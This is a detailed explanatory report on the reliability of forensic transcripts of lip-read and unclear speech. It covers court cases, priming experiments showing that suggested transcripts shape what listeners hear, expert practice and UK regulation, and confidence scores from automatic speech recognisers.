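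The Independent's *CPS to stop using lip-reader after lawyer challenges her CV* reports that Rees had been involved in more than 700 criminal trials. A defence barrister accused her of misleading a court with a CV that suggested she had an Oxford degree. Rees accepted that she had not finished the degree and said the CV was meant to show only that she had completed the first two years. She said her evidence was highly reliable and that she watched sections of tape 40, 50 or 60 times. The CPS began contacting people convicted in cases where she had given evidence for the prosecution. The dispute was about her qualifications and did not establish how many of her readings were wrong.

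Rees later worked on an Australian case. The Hawkesbury Gazette's *Heavy hands* reports that security staff at Melbourne's Crown Casino pinned a customer, Anthony Dunning, to the floor in July 2011, and that he died in hospital four days later. Hill writes that Rees produced a nine-page transcript from the casino's CCTV in 2012. Prosecutors, helped by her evidence, charged one guard with manslaughter and others with assault.

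Hill calls Rees the first expert lip-reader to give evidence in Australia. Tim Reedy, a British lip-reader, says in *Working as an expert forensic lipreader* (Reedy, 2025) that he was the first whose transcript an Australian judge accepted as credible evidence. Both claims could be true if Rees gave evidence but no judge accepted her transcript as credible.

The broadcaster Network Ten hired Reedy to lip-read CCTV of Bruce Lehrmann and Brittany Higgins at a Canberra bar, for a defamation case that Lehrmann had brought against it. A judge heard the case without a jury. Lehrmann's lawyers objected that the report could be guesswork and did not show how sure Reedy was of each passage. Network Ten then supplied a key marking where Reedy was uncertain, where he could not choose between two or more words, and where the words could not be lip-read. Justice Lee admitted the report with this key,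 as he explains in the Federal Court of Australia's *Lehrmann v Network Ten Pty Limited (Expert Evidence)* (2023).

Lee heard from Reedy in person before confirming the decision in the Federal Court of Australia's *Lehrmann v Network Ten Pty Limited (Expert Evidence) (No 2)* (2023). He saw merit in the objection that there was no established standard for judging Reedy's skill, but he treated this as a reason to consider carefully how much weight the evidence deserved, not to exclude it. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that the court did not need to place weight on Reedy's evidence when deciding the case.

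Reedy's evidence shows how hard it can be to interpret a lip-reader's confidence. OverSixty reports that he was "very certain" that Lehrmann had said some drinks were "all hers, all hers", but also described the phrases as "more than 50 per cent" accurate. A court would treat a probability of 51% very differently from near-certainty. Reedy also said the footage suggested Lehrmann had been "plying" Higgins with alcohol, according to The Canberra Times, a conclusion about Lehrmann's behaviour that went beyond reading his lips.

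Even when lip-readers agree on the words, their evidence may not settle a case. In 2012, a magistrate acquitted the footballer John Terry of racially abusing an opponent. Two lip-readers agreed on the words he had used, but they could not tell whether he had meant them as an insult or was repeating an accusation he thought the other player had made, because no video showed what came before.

All these cases involved human lip-readers. No court is known to have admitted an automatic lip-reader's output as evidence of what someone said. *Luttrell* would not be a straightforward precedent for this, because the court accepted lip-reading as a human skill that need not meet the standards of a scientific method. A developer can test software on thousands of clips with known wording, so a court would have good reason to ask for the results.

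### What an honest report would contain

Lawyers in *Luttrell* asked the Court of Appeal to issue guidelines for lip-readers, but it declined. Expert Witness' *Forensic Lip Reading* (2019), a paper from a lip-reading firm, recommends following the draft procedures anyway. Under these procedures, the lip-reader receives only the video and a reference number, and nobody tells them whether their first readings fit what the investigators hoped to find. They log each viewing, including interpretations they later abandon.

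The final transcript should identify the speakers, mark uncertain passages and list alternative readings. It should also show where the lip-reader relied on information about the case. For example, if "gun" fits the mouth movements, the transcript should say that "cut" and "can" may fit too, and explain why the lip-reader chose one word over the others. The draft procedures also call for disclosing any independent tests of the lip-reader's ability.

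An honest report would also describe the footage, including the camera angle, the frame rate, the width of the mouth in pixels and any editing or enhancement. Some footage should not get a transcript. *Expert Lipreader*, a British provider's page, says its lip-readers first judge whether a clip can be lip-read and then take about an hour per minute of footage.

If software produced the reading, the report should name the exact version and give its error rate on similar footage. It should include the other candidate sentences and, if possible, the result of running the software on video without speech. A human lip-reader could then read the same clip without seeing the software's version. Agreement between the two would only provide limited support for the reading, since both may choose the more common of two homophenes (words that look the same on the lips).

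### Investigative lead or evidence with a warning

Hill thinks lip-reading can assist investigations but should be regulated before courts use it at trial. Patricia Thornton, a former head of a school for deaf children whom Hill interviewed, considers it unreliable as forensic evidence. Investigators, unlike a jury, can test a doubtful reading. For example, if a lip-reader thinks a suspect named a garage, police can search it. Anything they find there is evidence in its own right, and the prosecution may not need the transcript.

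Even when police use a reading only as a lead, a wrong name can send them to an innocent person's home and influence how they interpret later evidence. Excluding all lip-reading from trials would also do harm, since a silent video may be the only record of a threat or of a remark that supports the defence. Under *Luttrell*, courts can admit such evidence when the footage is clear, the witness is skilled and other facts support the reading.

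Relying on a warning is hardest to justify when the dispute is about homophenes, words that look the same on the lips. A judge can tell jurors that lip-readers make mistakes, but they still won't know whether this lip-reader has made one. Jurors can replay an audio recording and may hear the disputed word themselves, but few could check a lip-reader's transcript by watching the video. If "gun" and "cut" look the same, jurors should give the video no weight in choosing between them, and after a warning to be cautious they may still give it some.

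A warning may be enough for a long, clearly filmed conversation if the lip-reader has performed well in independent tests, knew nothing about the case and listed the alternatives. A disputed word with plausible homophenes should remain a lead unless other evidence can settle it. Investigators should also use automatic lip-reading only for leads until developers have measured its accuracy on real surveillance footage. Even then, a court could not determine from a good average score which of two homophenes a suspect had used.

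## Why checking a transcript against the recording misses errors

Organisations that use speech recognisers usually rely on a person to catch the mistakes. Harrington and colleagues note, for example, that the College of Policing expects a human to check AI output. For a transcript, this normally means reading the machine's text while playing the recording. The method catches many errors when the speech is clear, but with unclear speech the text can change what the reviewer hears, so that a wrong word seems to match the sound.

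### How a written word changes what people hear

Listeners combine sound with expectation, usually without noticing. *Confirmation Bias for Degraded Forensic Audio Evidence* (Giroux, 2022) describes experiments with a sentence that was missing the sound just before "eel". People tended to hear "peel" when the sentence ended with "orange" and "wheel" when it ended with "axle", and sometimes did not notice that a sound was missing. A transcript can prime listeners in the same way by giving them the word before they hear it.

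The earlier example of "gum" and "gun" shows why even a careful reviewer may let a wrong word stand. If the transcript has "gun" and the software gets nine words in ten right, the reviewer may think it sensible to start with odds of 9 to 1 for "gun". If the recording sounds only slightly more like "gum", those odds will barely change, and the reviewer will accept "gun".

Those starting odds are too high. The nine-in-ten figure is an average that includes many clear words, and software is right much less often about words that are hard to hear. The software also worked from the same recording, so a reviewer who treats the printed word as independent evidence and then adds the sound counts the sound twice. This does little harm on a clear recording, because the sound easily outweighs the reviewer's expectation.

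### The crisis-call experiments

In 1994 David Bain, a young New Zealander, called emergency services to report that he had found his family dead. A court later convicted him of murdering them. Before his retrial in 2009, a police officer who was digitising the call thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides rejected that reading. The retrial jury heard the call without those four seconds and acquitted Bain.

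In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) used the recording to explore what might have happened if jurors had seen the officer's version. They randomly divided participants into two groups, revealed evidence about the case in stages, and suggested the incriminating phrase to only one group. Fraser (2011), in a summary with the same title, reports that 190 people took part. Almost nobody heard the phrase unprompted, but about 30% of the group given the suggestion then heard it. Around half of those still heard it at the end, after learning that the experts had rejected it.

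In the other group, 14% heard the phrase at the end, although they had come across it only in an account of the experts rejecting it. People who heard the phrase were also more likely to consider the caller guilty. The phrase may have persuaded them, or they may have already distrusted him and so been more likely to hear it.

Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, tested whether a more plausible alternative would protect listeners. Fifty students first listened to a 15-second extract without any suggestion, and none heard "I shot the prick". The researchers then told half the students that some people heard that phrase, and later that some people heard "I can't breathe". The other half received the suggestions in the opposite order. All the students could replay the extract as often as they liked.

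In both groups, about half accepted "I shot the prick" after reading it. Among the students who saw that phrase first, nearly all who accepted it were confident, yet all but one of them changed their minds after the next suggestion. The number of students who heard no words fell from 19 to 7 after the first suggestion. This effect is a particular danger with machine transcripts, because software sometimes prints words for sounds that are not speech.

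The students had to say whether the caller "might have said" the phrase, and someone could agree to that without hearing the words distinctly. This wording may partly explain why so many accepted the phrase, but their confidence suggests that they weren't just being agreeable.

In *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there* (Fraser, 2018), Fraser made up the phrase "Adelaide bank account" and suggested it to listeners. She first asked 76 people to transcribe a minute of a very unclear covert recording from an Australian murder case. One wrote the full phrase, and another 19 wrote just "bank account". She then asked 37 of the 76 to find the full phrase in the recording. Twenty-five said they definitely heard it, and the other 12 thought they did.

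The remaining 39 looked for "at the start we made a pact", a phrase from the police transcript that nobody had written unprompted. About three in ten found it. Giroux explains that police took the phrase as proof that a father had planned the killing with his son. The father received a 30-year sentence, ten years longer than the son's.

A suggestion can also affect how listeners hear other parts of a recording. In the 15-second section just before the one with the supposed bank account, 3% of listeners wrote "bank" at first, but 37% of those who transcribed the recording again after the Adelaide suggestion did. One wrong phrase in a machine transcript could similarly mislead a reviewer about the sentences around it.

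### What listeners know about the case

Knowing about an investigation can prime listeners before they see a transcript. Police who were expecting evidence about drugs thought they heard two people discussing drug weights. Richard Rhodes's independent transcript of the gym conversation showed that the police were wrong. Harrington writes that the police version could have reached a jury if nobody had commissioned an independent one. A colleague checking the police version would have been primed to hear talk of drugs by both the suspected crime and the transcript itself.

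In 2011, Lange and colleagues tested this effect with degraded recordings of innocent sentences. As Giroux describes it, they told some participants that the speakers were criminal suspects and others that they were job candidates, and gave a third group no information. The group expecting suspects was more likely to mistake a sentence like "I never meant to charm her" for "I never meant to harm her". The incriminating context multiplied the odds of such a mistake by about 4.6. In a second experiment, transcripts with incriminating errors had a similar effect.

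Giroux repeated the first experiment with new material. She had 417 people transcribe 48 innocent statements that she had filtered to remove the higher frequencies, which carry much of the information about consonants. People who knew nothing about the speakers misheard 23% of the statements as incriminating, compared with 31% for people who believed the speakers were criminal suspects and 28% for those who also believed that eyewitnesses had identified them. The extra evidence therefore did not increase the bias.

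These percentages would not apply directly to police work. Giroux chose statements that had produced the effect in a pilot test. Every statement was also innocent, so expecting a crime could only mislead. In a real investigation, the same expectation would sometimes help a listener recognise a genuine threat. The experiments show that context changes what people hear, but they don't measure how often it helps.

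### People correcting machine transcripts

Researchers at York asked people to find and correct the errors in a machine transcript. One error was "Yeah I know" where the speaker had said "But yeah, no". Harrington told the House of Lords committee that only 40% of participants corrected it. In a police interview, "Yeah I know" could read as a suspect accepting an accusation, and "But yeah, no" as denying it.

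Participants had similar trouble with place names and pronouns in a pilot study by Harrington and James Tompkinson, which Harrington and colleagues describe. Fewer than half corrected these errors, even though the audio was good. Such errors often read well and sound close to the original.

Even experts can miss errors when they check a transcript against the recording. When Harrington and colleagues prepared reference transcripts for their Bradford and Leicester recordings, Buckley corrected the machine's text first, then Wormald did, and then Harrington went through it several more times. The early rounds missed several of the software's errors, and the three concluded that their extensive phonetic training had not necessarily protected them from priming.

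None of this shows how much of the problem was priming. A reviewer might also miss "no" because they were tired, trusted the software or had stopped listening closely. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare reviewers with people who transcribed the same clips from scratch. Harrington and colleagues call for more research on priming by machine transcripts. They also cite a warning that people may check a system's output less and less carefully once they regard it as "good enough".

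Replaying a clear passage may let a reviewer catch an error they first missed through inattention. But if the passage is unclear and the printed words have changed what the reviewer hears, replaying it may only make those words seem more certain.

### Where clear audio stops protecting a reviewer

Determined human reviewers can find and correct many errors. Harrington and colleagues identified 1,341 errors in little more than an hour of clear speech by correcting the machine's text. Their repeated rounds of correction took far more effort than a police force is likely to put into a routine interview.

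Giroux's second experiment shows how this protection weakens as the sound gets worse. She played 458 people 42 innocent statements, of which a third were clear, a third mildly degraded and a third moderately degraded. In a pilot test, listeners had identified roughly 60–85% of a mildly degraded statement and 30–55% of a moderately degraded one. Some participants had to verify transcripts that contained planted incriminating errors. They read each transcript just before the statement played, then typed what they heard. The table gives the share of statements that people misheard as incriminating.

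| What participants knew | Clear | Mildly degraded | Moderately degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the speakers | 5% | 19% | 15% |
| The speakers were criminal suspects | 12% | 29% | 27% |
| A transcript with incriminating errors | 22% | 44% | 57% |

With clear sound, people checking a false transcript made an incriminating misreading 22% of the time, more than four times the rate of people without a transcript. With moderately degraded sound, they did so more than half the time. The case for ordinary review therefore no longer holds once an unaided listener can make out only about half the words. Even the best human transcribers were close to that level on the band rehearsal described earlier.

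When the audio went from mildly to moderately degraded, the false transcripts became more misleading, but knowing that the speakers were suspects did not. Listeners who have only a general suspicion still have to work out the words that a transcript would give them.

Some participants may have copied the transcript without listening properly. Someone in a police office who did the same would also leave the wrong word in the transcript. The planted errors all made sense and were meant to sound like the recording, so the percentages are most relevant to machine errors of that kind. Reviewers should find nonsense easier to spot.

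Giroux suggests that people mistake ease for accuracy because a wording that comes to mind quickly feels right. With moderately degraded sound, participants who had seen a transcript took 239 milliseconds per character to respond, while those who knew nothing about the speakers took 319. With clear sound, the groups did not differ significantly. Response speed statistically accounted for only part of the effect, so other causes probably contributed.

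### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Evidence that warnings help is limited. In a third experiment, Giroux gave some participants the standard Canadian jury instructions on recordings and transcripts. These participants made fewer incriminating misinterpretations than those without the instructions if they listened soon after reading a false transcript, but not if they listened a week later. A warning might therefore help a reviewer who reads and listens in one sitting. Fraser and colleagues concluded from the crisis-call study that a judge's caution was unlikely to overcome priming.

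People can still accept a false suggestion about what a recording says after first listening without one. Every participant in Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment did this, and about half still accepted the false phrase later. Writing down the words may make people slightly more doubtful. All 37 people in Fraser's Adelaide group said they heard the made-up phrase or thought they did, but of the 30 who then transcribed the recording again, only 24 wrote the phrase in full.

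The first listening is still useful if the reviewer writes down what they hear in a version that nobody can later alter. In Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment, these records would have shown that none of the 50 listeners heard "I shot the prick" before reading it. First versions can also help identify the words that the audio supports. In one quarter of Fraser's recording, 93% of listeners wrote "money" without prompting but disagreed widely about the words around it.

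Experiments directly support withholding case facts from reviewers, because people who knew nothing about the speakers made fewer incriminating misreadings. But withholding these facts is not enough if the reviewer can still see a suggested transcript. When the sound was moderately degraded, knowing that the speakers were suspects raised the rate of incriminating misreadings by 12 percentage points, and a false transcript raised it by 42. Some facts, such as the names of people and streets, can help a listener recognise what was said, so forensic experts often start without case information and receive relevant details later.

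A blind second transcript, written by someone who has seen neither the machine's text nor the case file, avoids both influences. The gym conversation shows that a blind transcript can expose a serious mistake, and the priming experiments give good reason to expect the method to work more generally. But those experiments did not test whether comparing a machine transcript with a blind one produces a more accurate final version.

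Before the Australian retrial of Jason Roberts for the murder of two police officers, an outside agency transcribed covert recordings and detectives then amended the text. McMahon and Fraser (2023), in *Transcripts of indistinct audio recordings*, argue that such amendments cancel the advantage of using an independent agency. They add that lawyers and judges who check a transcript against the audio are also open to priming.

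The main obstacle to blind transcription is the time it takes. Harrington and colleagues note that transcribing speech by hand often takes four to ten times the length of the recording, so a second transcript of every interview would use up much of the time that software saves. A police force could instead commission a second transcript only of passages that may affect a charge or verdict, from someone who has not seen the machine's version.

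Reviewing only the passages that software flags as doubtful would take less time, but it would miss any errors the software fails to flag. On difficult clips, even the best of the Whisper hallucination detectors described earlier missed about four in ten of the transcripts with invented text. Software also cannot flag words that it left out of the transcript.

Ordinary flagging leaves the suggested word visible to the reviewer. A system could instead hide each flagged passage until the reviewer had typed what they heard, then show the two versions together. This would preserve what the reviewer heard before the suggestion could influence them, with little extra effort. However, the experiments on priming did not test such a system, and the reviewer would still see any errors the software failed to flag.

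## How forensic experts transcribe unclear speech, and the standards they work to

Forensic phoneticians usually transcribe a difficult recording several times, starting before anyone tells them what it is supposed to contain. Laboratories and private practitioners developed this method, partly from research on priming. They differ on some details, and no official body prescribes the method.

The fullest account of current practice is a survey by Lauren Harrington and Richard Rhodes, reported in Harrington's *Towards improving transcripts of audio recordings in the criminal justice system* (2024). Twenty-eight practitioners responded between September 2021 and September 2022, 24 of whom work mainly in Europe, including eight in the United Kingdom. The responses were anonymous, and some laboratories may have sent more than one. The survey shows what experts say they do, not how accurate their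 transcripts are.

### From first draft to final transcript

In a laboratory with enough staff, one person can act as an information manager, reading the instructions from the police or lawyers and passing only the audio to the transcribers. The first transcriber listens through closed headphones in a quiet room. Specialist software lets them replay a sentence, a word or a single sound and see its frequencies on a screen. They write down the words they can make out and mark the places where they hear speech but can't make out the words. Some transcribers spread the work over several days. At a workshop Harrington and Rhodes held in 2023, one practitioner described replaying a recording the next day and wondering how they had ever heard what they had written.

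A second transcriber does the same without seeing the first draft. When the two compare their versions, the disagreements show where the sound may support more than one reading. They replay and discuss those passages, then settle on one wording, keep both, or mark the passage as unintelligible.

The information manager releases facts about the case only after this, and in stages, a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The transcribers log what they learned and when. Suppose a covert recording contains a word that could be "gum" or "gun", and police found a pistol in the speaker's flat. If both transcribers wrote "gun" before they heard about the pistol, that knowledge cannot have influenced them. If "gun" appeared only afterwards, a court can see this from the log and has reason to discount it.

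Experts disagree about how much context to use. Some survey respondents work without any case information, to avoid priming. Harrington and Rhodes find this understandable, since an opposing lawyer could argue that knowing the context makes a transcriber less impartial. Others think a transcriber who knows, for example, that a recording comes from an aircraft cockpit will recognise more technical terms. Fraser and colleagues concluded in 2023 that individual transcribers with no context cannot realistically be expected to produce demonstrably reliable transcripts. Harrington and Rhodes knew of no research on which facts help a transcriber and which mislead, so practitioners have to decide for themselves.

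In the final transcript, plain text usually means that the expert is fully confident. Brackets mark less certain words, and a slash separates alternatives, as in "good (night/might)". An ellipsis or a label such as "[unintelligible]" marks speech that nobody could make out. Seven respondents also indicate how many syllables are missing, if they can tell. This helps a lawyer test a proposed reading, because a gap of about three syllables cannot contain a ten-syllable threat. In the accompanying report, according to Harrington, the expert explains the limits of the recording and says that they may revise the transcript if further relevant information emerges.

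If transcription takes 60 to 100 times the length of the recording, four hours of indistinct speech from a car would take one person 240 to 400 hours, or six to ten working weeks. Some experts therefore write independent drafts only of the passages that the client picks out as important. This saves a lot of time, but which words get the most careful treatment then depends on what the client believes about the recording. The police could miss an innocent explanation and so not select the passage that contains it.

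### How closely experts follow the procedure

| Practice | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Two or more people work on a transcript | 20 of 28 |
| They write independent drafts first | 13 of those 20 |
| The transcript goes through at least two drafts | 24 of 28 |
| The transcript shows more than one level of confidence | 26 of 28 |
| The transcript gives alternative readings where a word could be either of two | 13 of 28 |
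| The expert consults the client's own transcript from the start | 1 of 28 |
| A speech recogniser writes any of the words | 0 of 28 |

Most of the experts who start with independent drafts work in government laboratories. In the other seven cases where several people work on a transcript, each new draft builds on the last. Private laboratories tend to prefer this method, and one workshop participant suggested that they do so to keep costs down because they have to compete on price. An existing draft can prime the colleague who checks it, just as a machine's text can prime a police officer. Several practitioners therefore favoured a compromise in which one person transcribes the clear stretches for a colleague to check, and two people transcribe the poor-quality ones independently.

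Experts have become more careful about other people's transcripts. In Rhodes's 2015–16 survey, about a fifth of the 26 respondents consulted an existing transcript from the beginning, compared with one in 28 in the later survey. The finding on speech recognisers may be out of date, because the later survey closed the month OpenAI released Whisper. However, Harrington told the House of Lords Public Services Committee in 2025 that speech recognition still had no place in transcribing poor-quality forensic audio.

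Limited evidence suggests that the procedure produces better transcripts. In 2012, two researchers at Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office compared phonetics experts with colleagues who had no phonetic training. The experts made significantly fewer errors, and experts working in groups did better than those working alone. The test involved only seven individual experts and two groups, of two and three people.

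Fraser argues in *Forensic Transcription* that giving the task to experts in acoustic phonetics does not solve every problem, because transcribing indistinct evidence differs from the analysis they normally do. Experts also learn little from experience when they never find out what the speakers said. One survey respondent wrote that "you never know when you are good in a certain case". Harrington and Rhodes suggest testing experts on conversations recorded by two microphones at once, with one recording good and the other poor. The experts would hear only the poor recording, and their transcripts would be checked against the good one.

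### Analysing a questioned utterance

Sometimes the parties agree about most of a recording but dispute a few words. If the prosecution hears "gun" and the defence hears "gum", an expert can compare the disputed word with undisputed words from the same speaker. The resonances of a vowel change one way as the lips close for "m" and another way as the tongue rises for "n". The expert measures these changes in the disputed word and in the speaker's undisputed "m" and "n" words, then judges which group the disputed word resembles more.

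The expert can express the answer as a likelihood ratio. Measurement makes the comparison depend less on what the expert thinks they hear, but the expert still has to decide where each sound begins and ends.

Morrison, Lindh and Curran did this calculation for the Swedish murder case described earlier, using measurements of the witness's 29 undisputed examples of "dom" and 16 of "Tim". The simplest method fits a bell-shaped curve, or its equivalent in several dimensions, to each word's measurements. The height of each curve at the disputed word's measurements is their probability density under that reading, and dividing one height by the other gives the likelihood ratio.

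The disputed word was far out in the tail of the "Tim" curve, where the height is close to zero. Dividing by such a small number produced an enormous likelihood ratio in favour of "dom", which Morrison and colleagues judged unrealistic and very unreliable. A simplified example with invented figures shows why. After a "t", the vocal cords start to vibrate later than after a "d". Suppose this delay has the following values:

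| | Examples | Mean delay | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dom" | 29 | 15 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| "Tim" | 16 | 60 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| Disputed word | 1 | 15 milliseconds | |

The disputed word is exactly at the mean for "dom" and 4.5 standard deviations below the mean for "Tim". With bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio is:

e^(4.5² / 2) ≈ 25,000

But sixteen examples are not enough to estimate the spread of "Tim" precisely. If its true standard deviation were 12 milliseconds instead of 10, which is quite possible, the ratio would fall to about 1,400. An expert who told a court "25,000" would be relying on the shape of the curve in a region where there were no examples.

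Morrison and colleagues tried two methods that allow for this. One uses Hotelling's T², a statistic that takes account of how uncertain the means and spreads are when the samples are small. The other averages over the values that the means and spreads could plausibly have. In one dimension, with no prior information about those values, the averaging replaces each bell curve with a Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails. For n examples with mean m and standard deviation s, this distribution has n − 1 degrees of freedom, is centred on m and has the scale:

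s × √(1 + 1/n)

In the invented example, this reduces the likelihood ratio from about 25,000 to about 720, which could affect a verdict. Someone who began with odds of 99 to 1 for "Tim" would end with odds of about 250 to 1 for "dom" under the first ratio, but only about 7 to 1 under the second.

In the real case, both methods gave more believable results than the simple curves. Morrison and colleagues concluded that experts should not accept a very large likelihood ratio at face value when they have little data.

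### Why few analysts give numbers

Most of the survey respondents who mark levels of confidence used brackets, and only two described giving each passage a numerical score or a written assessment. A numerical score is also a personal judgement, not a likelihood ratio.

To calculate a ratio, an expert needs clear examples of the disputed sounds from the same speaker, preferably on the same recording. The Swedish case was unusually favourable because the witness used both words many times in a police interview. A man on a covert recording may say "gun" or "gum" only once, and little else he says may be intelligible. The expert could record him later in an interview room, but people speak differently there, and the background noise and microphone would also differ. Samples from other speakers would introduce differences between voices.

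The ratio also compares only the readings the expert puts into the calculation. If the witness had said a third word, a ratio of 720 in favour of "dom" over "Tim" would still be correct, even though both readings would be wrong. Long passages are even harder, because they may have dozens of plausible wordings and there is no undisputed version of the whole sentence to measure.

Words such as "confident" avoid false precision, but readers may not know how to compare them. One workshop participant pointed out that unbracketed text from a poor recording may be much less certain than unbracketed text from a good one, even though the transcriber has "full confidence" in both. Another participant suggested reporting how strongly the phonetic evidence supports each word instead of how sure the transcriber feels. An expert could do this without a number, for example by writing that the sound supports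 "gum" slightly more than "gun" but does not exclude either.

### Which standards bind an expert

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator sets quality standards for forensic work through a statutory code of practice. Version 2 of this Code, *Forensic science activities* (2025), came into force on 2 October 2025. The Code defines expert transcription as "questioned content analysis", but Harrington told the Lords that it sets no compliance requirements for this work. Transcription experts do not have to prove that they are competent or that their method works, whereas DNA laboratories must be accredited to an international standard.

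This had not changed by September 2026, when the Regulator's website still listed version 2 as the current Code. The year's first notice to laboratories, *Regulator's Notification* (2026), changed the rules for examining incident scenes, and *Regulator's notification 02-2026* opened a consultation on drug-testing devices. Digital Forensics Magazine (2026) sees version 2 as a sign that the Regulator will extend regulation to speech and audio analysis. An earlier set of codes had a dedicated appendix, *Speech and Audio Forensic Services* (2020), but the government now describes it as obsolete and replaced by the statutory Code.

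FCN (2026), a guidance document for forensic practitioners, explains that anyone whose work is subject to the Code must declare in every report whether they complied with it, whether they act for the prosecution or the defence. Transcription experts do not have to make this declaration, so a court may not learn whether they followed the Code. Harrington and Rhodes write that experts are nonetheless expected to follow it, and laboratories can choose to do so. For unclear speech, the Code's most useful requirement would be validation, which means proving that a method is fit for its purpose. To validate its transcripts, a laboratory would need to transcribe recordings with known wording and count how often its confident readings were wrong.

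The Criminal Procedure Rules for England and Wales do bind experts. An expert who cannot give an opinion without qualification must state the qualification. An expert must also summarise any range of opinion and give reasons for their own view. An expert who hears "gun" but knows that "gum" is also plausible should therefore say so, even though the Code does not require it.

Professional bodies have written several other texts, none of which is law:

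- The International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics (IAFPA) has a code of practice for its members. It tells them to make the limitations of phonetic analysis clear in reports and in court.
- The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a guideline on evaluative reporting in 2015. It asks experts to consider their findings under at least two competing propositions and to report the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio, in numbers or words.
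- ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic science, gained parts on interpretation and reporting in 2025. It takes a similar approach to evaluative opinions. A laboratory has to follow it only if a law, a contract or an accreditation body requires this.
- The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American body, publishes best-practice documents on handling and enhancing audio. Its guidance on error asks examiners to identify likely sources of error and explain how they reduced them.

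The ENFSI and ISO texts work well for a dispute over whether a speaker said "gum" or "gun", because the two readings serve as the competing propositions. They are harder to apply to a ten-page transcript, in which the expert makes thousands of small decisions about words that nobody has yet disputed.

### The House of Lords inquiry

Police typists and officers, not experts, probably produce most transcripts of unclear evidence. The House of Lords Public Services Committee examined this work in 2025, in an inquiry covering suspect interviews and indistinct audio. Scottish Legal News reports that the committee's chair, Baroness Morris, called equal access to justice a cornerstone of the criminal justice system, which requires a fair and accurate account of the evidence.

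Lord Blencathra, a member of the Public Services Committee, had been the Home Office minister who introduced the regulations on twin-deck tape recorders for police interviews in the 1990s. According to the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), he had assumed that courts would play the tapes and was "horrified" to learn that they did not. Kate Haworth told him that essentially nothing had changed since she criticised the practice in 2018. She thought it was a mistake to focus on how often transcripts go wrong, because every transcript carries a risk that courts could avoid by using the recording.

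James Tompkinson warned that playing the recording would not always be enough. A transcriber who can replay a phrase through good headphones may hear words that a jury cannot hear through courtroom loudspeakers. He recommended giving jurors listening conditions similar to the transcriber's.

Police witnesses described a system with little national consistency. Detective Sergeant Ben Stephenson said that Metropolitan Police typists take a two-day course and must reach a target typing speed, though accuracy matters more. Greater Manchester Police (GMP) has its own manual and had not recruited a typist for more than a decade. In a later session, Superintendent Mark Kenny said that the officer in charge of a GMP case checks each interview transcript and gives the court a statement confirming the check.

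This check is almost the reverse of what experts do. The officer knows the allegation and the other evidence, and reads a suggested wording before deciding whether the recording supports it. Kenny pointed out that the defence also receives the transcript and can challenge it, which is a safeguard if the lawyers have time to listen. But Detective Inspector Richard Kempshall told the committee that review often compounds errors. He had seen this the week before, in a trial whose transcripts contained several.

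In written evidence, Harrington proposed that police transcribers of unclear audio should be trained, independent of the case and, at least at first, unaware of its details. She also asked for a clear definition of which recordings need an expert, a standard way of sorting them, and more regulation of the experts. She argued that disputes over wording should be settled before a jury sees any transcript, because jurors who read two competing versions may favour whichever they read first. She did not recommend who should settle them, but thought neither jurors nor judges were best placed to do so.

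The committee wrote to Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, on 2 December 2025. Her reply for the government, *Letter from Sarah Jones MP To Baroness Morris* (Jones, 2026), is dated 10 February 2026, and Parliament published it two weeks later. Neither letter could bind a police force or an expert, and the Regulator's Code remained at version 2.

### Police guidance on machine transcripts

The day after the date on that reply, Jones told Parliament that police forces can find guidance on AI in a playbook and a covenant from the National Police Chiefs' Council, and in professional guidance that the council's lead on AI had helped the College of Policing to write (*Police*, Jones, 2026). The covenant commits forces to broad principles, such as using AI lawfully, transparently and accountably. The College expects a person to check AI output, and that expectation applies to transcripts too.

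Such guidance leaves a police force to work out how to check unclear speech adequately, given the risk of priming. Harrington advised the Lords that machine text should only be a first draft within a carefully managed process. She was particularly worried about evidence-storage systems that produce a transcript at the click of a button, because an officer could read it and be primed before anyone had decided whether the recording was suitable for automatic transcription.

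More specific rules may follow. In another 2026 answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces in *Police*, a minister says the new national centre for police AI will set national standards for all 43 forces and offer training and technical assurance. On 25 November, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) lists transcription and note-taking among the back-office uses of AI, although some transcripts may later become evidence.

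## Measuring how uncertain a speech recogniser is

National standards for police transcription could require software to report a confidence score for each word, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the word's chance of being right. Many recognisers already calculate these scores. A transcript could highlight the words with low scores or replace them with a marked gap. Both uses depend on the scores being low where the software is wrong. In a dispute over unclear speech, it also matters how much of a score comes from the recording and how much from language patterns the software has learned.

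### Scores from token probabilities

The cheapest scores come from probabilities that the recogniser calculates anyway. At each step, the decoder gives every token v in its vocabulary a raw number s(v). The softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)), summed over every token u in the vocabulary

A word may consist of several tokens, so the software has to combine their probabilities. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) lists the mean, the minimum, the maximum and the product as options. For a surname made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, these give 0.70, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.45. Jia and Van hamme use the mean, which can obscure one token's low probability when the other's is high. Bondarenko and colleagues tried the minimum, the product and the mean in Pisets,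 their system for transcribing lectures. The minimum and the product worked about equally well, and the mean did worse.

Correct words can get scores that are too low. Whisper can write the same spoken word as "cat" or "Cat", and as one token or two, so the word's probability is split among these versions. Beam search may also choose the second most probable token at a step because it gives the whole sentence a better score. Two tokens cannot both have a probability above 0.5, so the chosen token scores at most 0.5, even if it is right.

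Wrong words can get scores that are too high, because each probability depends on the words already written. If the decoder has mistakenly written "chewing", it may give "gum" a probability close to 1.

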